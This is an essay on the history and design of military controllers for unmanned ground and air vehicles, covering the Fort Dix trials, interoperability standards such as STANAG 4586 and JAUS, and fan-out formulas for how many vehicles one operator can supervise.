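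To send vehicles down a road, the operator planned the leader's route, which appeared on the map as a line of waypoints, and chose a formation for the rest. The settings included the order of the vehicles, the gaps between them, their speed, and how far one could stray before the software raised an alert. In the simulator the team built to test the screens, each vehicle then drove itself, following waypoints about 10 metres apart and using a simulated laser sensor to find a way around obstacles.

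The operator watched progress on the same map. The part of the route the leader had finished turned grey. A box marked where each following vehicle ought to be. The box was blue when the vehicle was in place, yellow when it had strayed past the limit and red when it was far out. A line from the box to the vehicle showed the way back. Alerts appeared on the map and in three other parts of the screen, so that an operator busy with another task would still notice them.

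If something went wrong, the operator could change the plan and leave the robot to carry on, or open a teleoperation screen and drive it by camera. The menu for unmanned ground vehicles listed monitoring, replanning and teleoperating next to one another, which is close to the supervisor's cycle that Sheridan and Hennessy described in 1984. But switching between them took time. A platoon leader can radio a human driver to change formation and the driver does it at once, whereas with a robot the leader has to tell the technician, who has to enter a new plan. Cosenzo and colleagues expected the robot would probably have to halt in the meantime, which could hold up the whole unit and put it in danger. The situation might also change again before the new plan was ready.

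Users had said they wanted to know only that a vehicle was out of formation, not how far out it was, but the interface could also display the distance in metres and several other measurements. The designers deliberately included more features than they might need, to find out which ones helped. They prepared an experiment to compare the new screens with the equipment soldiers already had, using a simulated convoy of four vehicles in which a vehicle would drift off course, change speed or stop. They left the results for a later report, so the design is evidence of what operators had found wrong with earlier screens, not of how well the new ones worked. The design appeared in April 2009, the month Gates announced that he would cancel the manned vehicles whose crew compartments it was meant to imitate.

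### Making one interface fit several sizes

The Army wanted soldiers to learn a single interface for use in vehicles and on foot. In 2004 TARDEC and the Army Research Laboratory set up a programme to develop a "scalable" interface, partly in response to the Science Board's 2002 findings. In *Human-Robot Teaming*, a 2005 paper on the programme, Tierney, Protzman and Samples explained that a consistent look on devices of different sizes would reduce training and mental effort.

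They were investigating two ways to do this. In the first, designers would draw versions of each control for large, medium and small displays. In the second, they would assign each piece of information a priority, and the software would fill the available space in order of priority. A crew station might then show a robot's video, map position, fuel, radio link and planned route together, while a handheld might have room only for the video and a warning that the link was failing. A controller for one job, such as diagnosing faults, could omit the controls that the job did not require.

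This approach makes the devices easier to learn, since a soldier who knows the symbols on one can read them on another. It helps less with the physical difficulty of using a smaller screen with bare or gloved fingers. A soldier on foot also has to watch the ground and hold a weapon, while a crew member has both hands free. The handheld computers of the time typically had a touch screen, a thumb pad and four or more buttons. Tierney and colleagues thought these controls were enough for simple driving, but that buttons might not be sensitive enough for fine control.

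A fixed order of priority also has drawbacks. The robot's position on the map may be the least urgent item while the robot is driving down a straight road, but it becomes the most urgent once the operator loses track of the robot. If the small screen has dropped the map by then, the operator has to search for the map.

Tierney and colleagues therefore expected that a soldier on foot might need different ways to give and receive information, including speech, gestures and devices that vibrate against the skin. These were still candidates. Speech recognition could help with menus, but nobody had established how well it would work for controlling robots directly, and noise and vibration made it less accurate. Gestures had the advantage of being silent. The handheld controllers that the Army fielded still relied mainly on a screen, a pen and joysticks.

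### Two platoons at Fort Dix

In the summer of 2008, the Army tried out two such controllers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, during a larger exercise on communications and sensors. *General Overview of the Use of SUGV and Centralized Controllers* (Pomranky, Kovach and Winslow, 2009) describes soldiers' experience using them.

The Army equipped one of the two participating platoons like a future FCS platoon, and the other like an existing platoon that had just received some early "spin-out" equipment. None of the equipment came from the FCS programme. A PackBot, a 40-pound tracked robot that the Army had been using since 2003, stood in for the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle. It had no autonomy, so somebody had to teleoperate it constantly. The controllers were commercial tablet computers with wireless routers attached, powered by military batteries that the soldier wore on a belt or body armour.

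Four soldiers used the controllers, two for each type.

| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Users | One in each platoon | Two in the FCS platoon |
| Job | Drive the robot and aim its camera | Watch the video and mark up pictures |
| Screen | 8.4 inches, 800 × 600 pixels | 10.4 inches, 1024 × 768 pixels |
| Controls | Joysticks on the sides, touch screen | Touch screen and pen, game controller |
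| Weight | Under 4 pounds | 4.18 pounds |

The Type II hardware included an ordinary game controller for driving robots, but Type II users did not have permission to drive them. One user worked beside the FCS platoon's driver, and the other was always elsewhere. The soldiers trained on an obstacle course with mock roadside bombs until they were comfortable with the robot.

They generally found the software easy to use. They could drive the robot, zoom its camera, save a still picture, draw on it and send it into the network, where commanders could see it. On one mission the driver parked the robot behind a container about 50 metres from the opposing force and sent back very detailed pictures. On another, a driver used the noise of a drone overhead to cover the robot's noise while it moved closer. In both cases the platoon could watch its objective without exposing a soldier.

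The radios were a constant problem. The robot, the controllers and the platoon's trucks formed a wireless network in which each device could relay signals for the others. In earlier tests a single hop between two devices had sometimes reached about 400 metres, but in mixed terrain the experimenters counted on only about 185. The FCS platoon had four trucks that could act as relays, so it could extend its network over several hops. The other platoon had one truck, which had to stay within about 185 metres of the driver. One soldier said, "In a real combat situation, I would never have them this close."

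Adding trucks did not solve the problem, because the FCS platoon's drones and ground robot both relied on the commander's truck to connect to the wider network. The truck could not be in the best place for both, since it had to stand in the open to reach the drones and stay close enough to the robot to keep it connected. The drones seemed to get priority, and the robot kept losing its connection. This is a small example of what could go wrong with the FCS plan to run everything over one network.

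A weak link degraded the driver's video. To save bandwidth, the experimenters usually kept the video to 320 × 240 pixels and no more than seven frames per second, and operators could see video from only one of the robot's cameras at a time. The low-resolution driving camera was too poor for identifying people, so operators tended to use the better camera for everything. The problem almost disappeared within range, but when operators pushed the range limit, the video could drop to about one frame per second and they had to stop and wait. At that rate, a robot moving at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second would travel about twice its own length between frames.

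Sunlight made the Type I screen nearly useless, so soldiers had to find shade before they could drive. The Type II screen was supposed to be readable outdoors and was somewhat better, but its users also complained about glare. At night, even at their dimmest, the screens were bright enough to reveal a soldier's position to anyone with night-vision goggles, and one soldier's goggles whited out. The robot's night camera had a range of only three to five feet.

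Soldiers wearing heavy winter gloves or chemical protection suits could not press the buttons on the Type I. The Type II had on-screen buttons about a quarter of an inch across, which a soldier in light gloves could press with a pen. Soldiers using either type had trouble hitting the right button with the pen, probably because the touch screens needed frequent calibration. The neck straps were painful to wear. Soldiers attached the Type I to their body armour with metal rings and cable ties. Branches pulled wires out of the Type II as soldiers walked through the woods.

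The most important finding was that both types of controller drew soldiers' attention away from their surroundings. Drivers concentrated so hard on the robot that they could not protect themselves, and the platoons had to assign another soldier to guard them. "I need another man to carry my weapon and provide security for me," one driver said. Type II users did not drive, but watching video and marking up pictures distracted them too. Soldiers with both types of controller also lost track of where the robot was relative to them. When that happened, the Type II user next to the driver could no longer help much with navigation.

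One small robot could therefore occupy a driver and a guard, and in the FCS platoon two viewers also spent part of their time watching its video. Fort Dix was not a fair test of the Science Board's hope that one soldier might run four robots, since a robot that drove itself would have needed less attention. But the experience of the Type II users suggests that even with a self-driving robot, looking at what it has found would take one person's full attention.

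The evidence is also limited in other ways. Pomranky and colleagues observed the missions, interviewed the soldiers and gave them a questionnaire, but did not measure workload. With two users per controller, they had too few people for statistical tests. They had chosen the hardware because it was available and could run the software in the field for about 30 days, without considering details such as button size. A better tablet could have fixed the glare, the straps and the loose wires. The attention problem is harder to blame on the tablets, and it fits Morrison and colleagues' argument that screens poorly suit soldiers on foot who have to watch their surroundings. The event did not test their remedy, since neither controller replaced any of its pictures with sound or touch.

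### The Common Controller

While the Army was testing these substitutes, Lockheed Martin was developing the real device. In December 2006 the company announced that a prototype had controlled a ground robot and two kinds of small drone, both manually and by following preset plans (Lockheed Martin, 2006). The next year SAIC awarded it a contract for the device, then called the Centralized Controller Device. The contract was potentially worth more than $35 million through 2014, according to DefenceTalk's *Centralized Controller For Unmanned Air And Ground Systems* (2007). Lockheed Martin's partners were Honeywell and iRobot, which made the PackBot. Soldiers in each brigade were to use many of these controllers to operate nearly 750 systems in total, many of them stationary sensors that needed no steering.

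The device later became the Common Controller. Boeing, the programme's lead contractor, announced in *Preliminary Design Review Validates Technological Maturity of Future Combat Systems Common Controller* (2009) that the controller had passed its preliminary design review in April 2009. Such a review checks a design against its requirements before engineers work out the details. Soldiers had not yet tried the prototypes.

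At that point the controller was supposed to run the Class I drone, the three-and-a-half-ton MULE carrier, the backpack-portable Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle, ground sensors and some functions of other ground vehicles, and to show soldiers on foot what was happening around them. Defense Update's *FCS’ Combined Controller Passes Preliminary Design Review* showed a design concept with a 6.4-inch display. If the proportions were the same, that display had a little under 60 percent of the screen area of the smaller tablet at Fort Dix. It would have been easier to carry, but it had to serve all of these systems.

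The programme's shift to infantry brigades created another difficulty because the Army's network kit, which connected robots and sensors to higher headquarters, was designed to be carried in a vehicle, and infantry often go where vehicles cannot. In December 2009 the Army demonstrated a portable version at White Sands, New Mexico. *Common Controller for the Mobile Network Integration Kit Demonstrated* (Gammell, 2009) describes how a small robot inspected a bus full of visitors and photographed a "suspicious individual". The operator entered the picture and some data into the Common Controller and sent them through the portable kit to a command post several kilometres away. This distance was much greater than any at Fort Dix because a long-range radio carried the pictures to headquarters, but the robot did not have to be that far from its operator.

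The Army called the demonstration a success, but it was staged for guests and shows only that the connection could work. In another scenario from the same experiment, the operator sent a picture of a suspected bomber to a platoon, which set up a roadblock and caught the suspects. Officials acknowledged in the U.S. Army's *Army experiments to increase network connectivity for Soldiers* (2009) that, for the time being, soldiers needed several remote controls for their various unmanned systems.

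Lockheed Martin then changed the design considerably in response to user comments, according to Shephard Media's *AUSA 10* (2010), a report from the Army's annual trade show. The Army had dropped the transport and mine-clearing versions of the MULE in January 2010, and by the time of the show it expected the controller to run the small ground robot and the Class I drone. Major Mark Taylor, who helped manage the project, told Ann Roosevelt of *Defense Daily* that the Army now planned to introduce the controller starting with the fourth brigade instead of the tenth.

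In February 2011, before the Common Controller was ready, the Pentagon cancelled the programme that was buying the first package of equipment for infantry brigades. That package, which did not include the controller, had performed poorly and unreliably in a September 2009 test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2011). DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that the cancellation ended the Class I drone and both kinds of ground sensor, and allowed the Army to buy only two more brigade sets of the small ground robot. Only one of the two machines on the 2010 list remained, so there was little need for a shared controller.

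A year later, the U.S. Army's budget paper *FCS Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2012) listed an "improved hand controller" among the small robot's features. It is unclear whether the Common Controller influenced this improvement.

Many of the small drones that the Army has recently bought for short-range scouting come with controllers that work with only one model, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers Train With – And Praise – Nett Warrior System of the Future*. A unit with several kinds of drone therefore has to carry several controllers.

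## Making one controller work with many vehicles

Soldiers end up with so many controllers because the armed forces have usually bought each vehicle as a complete set. The maker supplied the vehicle, the radio link and the operator control unit, the hardware and software a person uses to direct the vehicle. These parts exchanged data in the maker's own format. Most military robots worked this way in 2008, according to Mobility Engineering's *Multi-Robot Operator Control Unit for Unmanned Systems* (2008), and a typical control unit could run only one type of vehicle or very few. Engineers call such closed systems stovepipes.

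The problem extended to cameras and other attachments. Hinton and colleagues (2011), who were working on a family of bomb-disposal robots, described robots with different data connections and private radio links, so parts from one would not work on another. An army then has to stock separate spares for each robot and train people to repair each one.

Stovepipes are especially awkward for a networked force because network-centric doctrine expects commanders to use sensors that belong to somebody else. According to the third edition of STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling drones, each country's drones had their own control stations, radio links and message formats. Images usually went from the control station to a separate analysis system before reaching the person who needed them. A commander who wanted the camera turned slightly had to ask the unit that owned the drone.

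### The Predator's ground station

The Predator drone had a ground station designed for it, where a pilot and a sensor operator sat at neighbouring consoles. In 1996 the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board named the interface between people and the system as the greatest deficiency in unmanned aircraft, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's report *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*.

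A decade later, AIN's *New UAV control system may cut Predator losses* (2007) reported that Raytheon had compared the Predator's displays to "an engineering diagnostics station", with complicated menus and keys that operators easily confused. Raytheon was selling a rival control station, although it had hired two former Predator operators to help design it. The article put the cost of 56 lost Predators at $224 million, or $4 million each, but many of those losses were unrelated to the displays.

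The official mishap reports are better evidence. Early ones typically listed mechanical trouble and the design of the operator's station as causes. In the three years to late 2006, the mishap rate fell to less than half its earlier level, but almost half of the reports from those years still cited interface problems as a cause or major factor. Anthony Tvaryanas, who had co-written a study of drone mishaps, told Adams (2005) that ground stations needed a thorough human-factors evaluation that designers could use to develop rules for drone interfaces.

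The best-documented accident involved a Predator B, a larger successor, which crashed in Arizona in 2006. The pilot's console locked up, so the pilot transferred control to the sensor operator's console. Each console had a lever that controlled the engine when the console was used to fly the aircraft, and the camera's iris when it was used to run the sensors. The checklist told the pilot to match the lever positions before switching. The pilot did not, so the second console's lever shut off the fuel, and the aircraft came down less than 100 yards from a large house.

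The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the missed checklist and the absence of an instructor from the ground station. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues traced it to the failed displays and the failed transfer of control. They also identified many latent errors (weaknesses that existed before the flight) that the board had not addressed.

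This crash happened partly because one console had to do two jobs, and its lever did something different in each. A common message format would not have prevented it, since both consoles already worked with the same aircraft. A controller for many vehicles can easily have the same fault on a larger scale, if a button that stops a ground robot does something else to a drone.

### Separating the controller from the aircraft

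STANAG 4586 divides a control station into two main parts. The core contains the map, the planning tools and the operator's screens, and should work with any compliant aircraft. The vehicle-specific module, generally supplied by the aircraft's maker, translates between common messages and the aircraft's own format. It can run on the ground, on the aircraft or partly on each. The standard defines the messages that pass between the core and the module, and a second set that connects the core to military command systems.

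The attraction is easy to calculate. Suppose that an alliance has 5 kinds of control station and 10 kinds of aircraft, and wants every station to work with every aircraft. The number of pieces of connecting software falls

from 5 × 10 = 50 to 5 + 10 = 15

because each station and each aircraft has to handle the common messages only once. The real saving is smaller. NATO acknowledged that a new aircraft may need its translator integrated and checked with every existing station. Translators also remain a steady business: Kutta Technologies' *STANAG 4586 Interoperability* advertises that the company has written more than 30.

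Sharing a drone need not mean handing it over completely, so the standard has five levels of interoperability.

| Level | What the level covers | What a borrowing platoon could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receiving sensor data indirectly | See pictures that another headquarters forwards |
| 2 | Receiving sensor data directly | Pick up the video from the drone itself |
| 3 | Controlling and monitoring the payload | Aim the camera |
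| 4 | Controlling and monitoring the aircraft, except launch and recovery | Fly the drone |
| 5 | Controlling and monitoring launch and recovery | Launch and land it |

In the third edition these levels are independent. A platoon could have level 3 control of the camera while the drone's owners kept level 4 control and flew the drone, which is very close to the doctrine's idea of borrowing a sensor. A station needs all of levels 3, 4 and 5 for full control. Level 2 and above also require compatible radios at both ends.

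### "Look at this point"

Suppose that an operator notices a truck parked by a bridge and wants the drone's camera to stay on that spot. Under STANAG 4586 the command goes through roughly these steps:

1. The operator clicks on the spot in the video. Some commercial control software already allows this, including a product described in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Mission-Critical Hardware & Software Technologies for Tactical UAVs & Unmanned Systems*. The core works out the latitude, longitude and altitude.
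2. The core sends two common messages. Message 19100 puts the camera into a mode that holds a fixed place on the ground, and message 19001 gives the coordinates.
3. The translator turns these messages into whatever commands this particular camera mount uses.
4. The mount turns, and the aircraft or its translator keeps correcting the aim as the drone flies on.
5. The translator converts the camera's reply into message 21101, which reports where the camera is actually pointing, how wide its view is and, if known, the coordinates at the centre of the picture.
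6. The video returns in a separate NATO format, and the core displays it with the status data.

The messages are extremely precise. Longitude occupies 32 bits, which divide the full circle into about 4.3 billion steps, so one step at the equator is

40,075 km ÷ 2³² ≈ 9 millimetres

The click will be much less accurate than that, especially if the drone's estimate of its own position is poor or the ground slopes. The status message therefore has a field that marks whether the reported coordinates are valid, but the designer must decide how to show an invalid position to the operator.

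The designer also has to decide when to tell the operator that the command has worked. The standard's acknowledgement message confirms only that a command arrived. A screen that marked the command as done as soon as this message came in would mislead the operator, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. A better screen would compare the requested point with the point in the status message and show any difference.

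The operator can also give the command in advance, which suits supervisory control. A command with an activity number of zero takes effect at once. With any other number, the core can attach conditions. For example, it can ask for a look at the bridge after waypoint 3 and before waypoint 9. The aircraft's side reports whether it can meet each condition and sends an update if that changes during the flight.

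Teleoperation fits the common message layer less well, because a pilot flying by hand needs a short, steady delay between moving the stick and seeing the result, and the layer guarantees no particular delay. Where manual control is critical, STANAG 4586 lets designers bypass the common messages and connect the controls directly to the translator, but that part of the station then depends on the aircraft again. Armed forces that want one controller for many vehicles therefore have a reason to prefer vehicles that steer themselves. This incentive is mild, since the standard still allows manual control, but it comes from the standard's engineering and would exist without any doctrine about fighting faster.

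Fault reporting is also only partly standardized. A standard alert can warn, in up to 80 characters of text, that an engine is too hot. For the details, the core opens a page designed by the aircraft's maker, which it cannot change, much as a browser opens a website. An operator who normally works with familiar screens may therefore have to read an unfamiliar one in an emergency.

STANAG 4586 lists the functions that a control station must give its operator, but it does not prescribe how many displays or which switches to use, so two compliant stations can look quite different. It also does not set how skilled operators must be or how units should share a drone. NATO warned in the third edition that compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability".

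### Ground robots and the inside of the controller

The equivalent standard for ground robots is the Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems (JAUS), which the Pentagon's Joint Robotics Program started in 1998, also to reduce the number of stovepipes. The paper *The Joint Architecture for Unmanned Systems, A Set of SAE Interoperability Standards* calls the approach sound but much of the technology too immature to standardise, since most development was still happening in laboratories. Waiting for the technology to mature reduces the risk of locking in a poor design, but the standard then has to deal with all the stovepipes that armies have bought in the meantime.

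SAE International, an engineering society, now maintains JAUS. The standard defines messages and how they travel, and groups the messages into services that a vehicle can offer. SAE's *AS6091 JAUS Unmanned Ground Vehicle Service Set* lists ten services for ground vehicles, and SAE reaffirmed it in April 2025. The bomb-disposal robots used JAUS too. In a later article, Hinton and colleagues described the first and smallest of them, a reconnaissance robot that had to fit in a backpack and came with a light handheld control unit.

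Vehicles and controllers that share messages still need compatible connectors, so the Army added an interoperability profile that also covers hardware. Mazzara (2016), in *Robotics & Autonomous Systems*, explained that each programme selects the parts of the profile it needs and includes them as technical requirements in its request for bids. The profile specifies, for example, a 13-pin connector for smaller attachments and supplies of 12, 24 or 48 volts, according to Connector Supplier's *Ending Disconnect Between Subsystems in Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. It also has a section on control units and their human-machine interface, so it addresses the operator's needs a little more directly than JAUS messages do.

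STANAG 4586 and JAUS mainly cover communication between a controller and a vehicle, while the US control-segment architecture (UCS) covers the software inside the controller. According to *The UAS control segment architecture* (Gregory, Batavia and colleagues, 2013), the Pentagon told the services in 2009 to develop UCS jointly for drones in Groups 2 to 5, all but the smallest. UCS divides the software into services with defined interfaces, messages and data, so that in principle the Pentagon could buy a route planner from one company and a video display from another. SAE International took over the architecture in April 2015, and its *AS6512B Unmanned Systems (UxS) Control Segment (UCS) Architecture* (2022) describes a library that also includes a government data model for autonomous ground vehicles.

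The Navy's Multi-robot Operator Control Unit (MOCU) is working software that a Navy laboratory began in 2001 as its first common controller. It can handle several dissimilar vehicles and sensors at the same time, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. Screens for particular missions still had to be developed separately. Between 2007 and 2012, a Navy design team developed MOCU displays and tested their usability with help from Littoral Combat Ship crews who hunt submarines.

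| | What it makes common | What designers still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| STANAG 4586 | Messages between a control station and a drone, and between the station and command systems | Screen layout, physical controls, close manual control |
| JAUS | Messages and services, mainly for ground robots | Screens, and the plugs and power that the Army's profile adds |
| UCS | Services, interfaces and data inside the control software | Which services to build, and how operators see them |
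| MOCU | One body of software for many vehicles | Displays for each mission, and links to new vehicles |

These efforts overlap, but none covers everything a platoon needs. *Towards a Common Controller Software Architecture* (Bruck, 2015) summarised an industry team's study of how to combine them. Departments that worked mostly on aircraft tended to leave out the emergency stop and teleoperation, while those that worked on ground robots left out complete mission planning and support for STANAG 4586. Bruck rated MOCU as mature and very close to a solution, but not modular enough for other companies to build on easily. He also warned that common software becomes obsolete for one kind of vehicle or another without a great deal of maintenance. The team's members came from robotics companies, which had a commercial interest in software they could extend.

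### The Army's renewed search

After the FCS Common Controller lost most of the machines it was supposed to run, the Army planned a common controller for a new backpack robot, the Common Robotic System (Individual). According to a briefing by Thomasmeyer, this controller had to take less than three minutes, with a goal of one, to gain control of any current Army or Marine Corps drone or ground robot used at battalion level or below. The briefing recommended using UCS and MOCU for this. Inside Defense reported that the company that won the robot contract would also develop the controller.

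Army officials later began to assess requirements for a "Universal Robotic Controller", according to Defense Daily's *Army Studying Potential Universal Robotic Controller, Details Plans For Fielding Ground Robots*. In March 2022 a handheld device from Kutta Technologies became part of another effort, the Soldier Robotic Controller programme, which aimed to run small drones and ground robots from one device (Defense Advancement's *Kutta Technologies Selected for US DoD Common Robotic Controller Program* (2022)).

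DefenseScoop's *‘The simpler, the better’* gives the clearest account of what soldiers wanted, drawn from officials' remarks at the Army's annual trade show in October 2023. In experiments with robotic combat vehicles, the Army had tried elegant controllers modelled on Formula One steering wheels, but soldiers preferred a laptop with a keyboard and mouse. One operator at the National Training Center, who played the video game War Thunder every day, was confident of controlling several robots and their payloads with a keyboard and mouse. Major General Curtis Buzzard, who commanded the Maneuver Center of Excellence, did not want soldiers to carry five controllers that required five kinds of battery and five kinds of training.

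Officials passed on this feedback without figures for speed or errors. A mouse also suits some soldiers better than others, since it needs a flat surface, and soldiers on foot at Fort Dix had struggled with much smaller devices. Brigadier General Geoffrey Norman thought the physical controller mattered less than common software, which would let a soldier move from one vehicle to another without learning a new system.

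Michael Cadieux, who directed the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, said the Army was working towards one operator for two robots. He described this ratio as an open question, with swarms as a hope for later, so it does not show that one soldier had managed two robots well in a trial. In 2002, the Science Board had hoped for twice as many, four robots per soldier. Defense Daily's *Army Maneuver Leaders Want Common Controller, More Autonomy To Effect Robotic-Enabled Formations* reports that Army leaders still wanted more vehicles for fewer people, and the same hardware for air and ground robots within five to fifteen years.

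A common controller can help an operator switch between two robots more quickly, but it does not reduce how often each robot needs help. MacDonald (2024), in *Human Centered Design Crucial to Unmanned Systems Operator & Mission Success*, argued that engineers should consider the operator's mental load from the start of a vehicle's design. That is difficult when one company designs the vehicle and another connects it to a controller years later.

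The Army has since tried to build on equipment that soldiers already carry. At a three-day event with the 10th Mountain Division, it worked on a "Common Control Solution" linking Nett Warrior, a smartphone-based system that soldiers wear, to the Army's short-range scouting drones and to commercial drones with their own controllers. According to Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027*, the Army hoped to field its first units combining soldiers and robots that year and wanted a common controller for them.

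The controller was still a priority in February 2026. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026), a briefing from the office that develops autonomy for Army brigades, listed "Accelerate Robotic Control Architecture" among its principles. Software for commanding groups of vehicles, such as the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, needs a similar common layer to control vehicles from different makers.

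The Army still buys from several companies at once to encourage competition. *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off* (U.S. Army, 2026) reports that after flight trials in Alabama in June 2026, the Army selected scouting drones from Parrot, Skydio, Skycutter, Teal and Vantage for the next stage. Having several suppliers gives the Army more choice and probably better prices, but each additional maker may bring another controller unless the contract requires the drone to work with a common one.

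## How many vehicles one person can supervise

A controller that works with every vehicle does not determine how many vehicles one soldier can run at once. The Army and its advisers' figures of two or four robots per soldier were only goals. Researchers have estimated the limit by calculating it from how often vehicles need help, or by giving people more simulated vehicles until their performance drops.

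How many vehicles one person can supervise depends heavily on what counts as control. One person can launch a hundred drones with a single button, and can perhaps monitor several dozen by watching their symbols and status lights on a map. Competent supervision is harder because the operator has to notice that a vehicle needs help, understand why, and give the right order before the delay does any damage. Manufacturers do not always distinguish between launching, monitoring and supervising. By 2007, Raytheon was advertising a system with which one operator could run several drones at once, and the defence company QinetiQ had shown that the pilot of a fast jet could direct a group of self-organising drones (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*). Such demonstrations, like today's swarm demonstrations, do not show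 how many of the vehicles the operator could have rescued if something had gone wrong.

The US Air Force needed a pilot and a sensor operator for each Predator, so it had a practical interest in what it called multi-aircraft control, in which one pilot would take charge of several drones. In a 2005 roadmap, the Pentagon called for research on when to allow this. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide the work into three nested loops, from the innermost outward: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating, and managing the mission and its sensors or weapons. If an inner loop fails, the outer ones fail too, so the operator has to deal with an aircraft that needs hand-flying before anything else.

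In 1999 a Predator crashed in Bosnia after ice formed on it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, attribute the crash to the extra workload, which delayed the crew's response too long. The crew had only one aircraft to control, and a pilot with four would also have had to leave the other three unattended. By 2007 autopilots could handle the innermost control loop on every military drone, but some organisations still insisted that a person fly the aircraft, which more or less rules out supervising a second one.

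### Neglect time and interaction time

The usual calculation requires two measurements, defined in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005). Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore performance to that level.

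Suppose that an operator has just finished helping one robot. It will run acceptably for NT minutes, and the operator is free for that long. Helping another robot takes IT minutes, so the operator can fit in NT/IT other robots before the first one needs attention again. Counting the first robot as well gives the fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one person can run:

FO = NT/IT + 1

A teleoperated robot has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is close to one. Designers can raise fan-out by making the robot more autonomous, which lengthens neglect time, or by improving the interface, which shortens interaction time.

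In October 2002 Curt Adams, who helped run the Army's vehicle electronics laboratory, told McHale (2002), in *Robotics are key to future of vertronics*, what he expected from the Army's follower robots. By 2006 they should need an operator only once every 30 minutes, or even less often. Adams did not say how long each intervention would take. If it took two minutes, the formula would give

FO = 30/2 + 1 = 16

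The figure of sixteen robots per soldier, four times what the Science Board hoped for, rests on forecasts, and other forecasts give a much lower number. The Army's goals for the same robots' speed and reliability imply a neglect time of only 1.5 minutes. With the same two-minute interaction, the fan-out is 1.5/2 + 1 = 1.75, which is not enough for a second robot. The two forecasts may be based on different terrain. A robot's neglect time is different on an empty road than in a wood, so no vehicle has a single fan-out.

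The number of robots one operator can supervise also depends on the level of performance the commander will accept. Crandall and colleagues point out that a higher standard shortens neglect time, because the robot falls below the standard sooner. An operator can therefore supervise fewer robots if they must do their jobs well than if they only need to keep moving.

The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and work independently. For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose that two drones can each fly alone for 20 minutes and then need one minute of help, while a ground robot can drive alone for only 90 seconds. The group is infeasible because the ground robot, the least independent vehicle, can't be left alone for the two minutes that the drones need. With only the drones,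 the operator would be idle most of the time.

### Why sixteen is too many

With sixteen vehicles, the operator in the example is always busy, because sixteen two-minute interventions take 32 minutes, which is one full cycle of neglect and interaction. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies that found performance gets significantly worse once operators are busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that ceiling, the operator could supervise eleven vehicles (0.7 × 16 ≈ 11).

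The vehicles would also have to take turns. If they get into trouble at random, and each does so every 30 minutes on average, the chance that at least one of the other fifteen will need help during a given two-minute intervention is

1 − e^(−15 × 2/30) ≈ 63 percent

With four vehicles in all, the same calculation gives about 18 percent. People can switch quickly between problems but solve only one complicated problem at a time, so the second vehicle has to wait.

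A soldier in combat also has to watch for threats, talk on the radio and move. If these duties take up half of the soldier's time, the maximum falls from sixteen vehicles to eight, even before applying the 70 percent ceiling. Some of these duties cannot wait two minutes while the soldier attends to a robot.

The formula's most awkward omission is errors, because it counts a wrong decision as a completed interaction. An operator who approved whatever the software suggested in five seconds would have a fan-out of 1,800/5 + 1, or 361. Any interface that encourages hasty approval will look very efficient by this measure. A fan-out figure therefore means little without a record of the operators' errors.

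### The time vehicles spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to include the time that vehicles spend waiting for a person. They distinguish three kinds of wait:

- Interaction wait (WTI) is the time a vehicle waits while the operator is already working on its problem.
- Queue wait (WTQ) is the time it waits while the operator deals with another vehicle.
- Wait from lost situation awareness (WTSA) is the time that passes because the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs help.

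The first kind is already part of interaction time. The other two add up to the extra wait:

WT = ΣWTQᵢ + ΣWTSAⱼ

where the first sum covers all the queues that form and the second covers all the lapses of awareness. The revised fan-out is

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

The brackets after IT show that IT includes the interaction wait; they do not indicate multiplication. NT and IT are averages for one cycle, so WT must also be the average wait per intervention.

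If a follower robot waits an average of one minute in the queue and another two minutes because nobody has noticed that it has stopped, the number of vehicles one person can supervise falls from sixteen to 30/(2 + 3) + 1, or seven. The table shows how quickly the number falls.

| Average wait per intervention | Calculation | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30/2 + 1 | 16 |
| 1 minute | 30/3 + 1 | 11 |
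| 3 minutes | 30/5 + 1 | 7 |
| 8 minutes | 30/10 + 1 | 4 |

The revised formula is harder to use than it looks because one of its inputs, the wait, depends on the number of vehicles the formula is supposed to predict. A queue measured with four vehicles will be shorter than one with sixteen. Cummings and Mitchell offered the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could actually handle.

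They measured the waits in a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves along planned routes, but the participants had to change the plans when targets or threats changed, answer questions from a simulated superior, and in most versions give the orders to arm and fire. Most of the twelve participants were officers or trainee officers, and nine had some experience as pilots. Each completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with thirteen.

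Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, 63 percent in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one, and queues caused much less of it. Participants left a drone circling over a target because they forgot to arm and fire, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Including the waits lowered the calculated capacity in the harder session by 36 to 67 percent, depending on which of four planning aids the participant had.

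One of the aids highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended ways to relieve them. Its users had the worst results because they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. The smallest loss, 36 percent, came with a version in which the computer armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds. That version had the highest calculated capacity and the best overall score, but Mitchell and colleagues reported that it also led to more of the worst errors, in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

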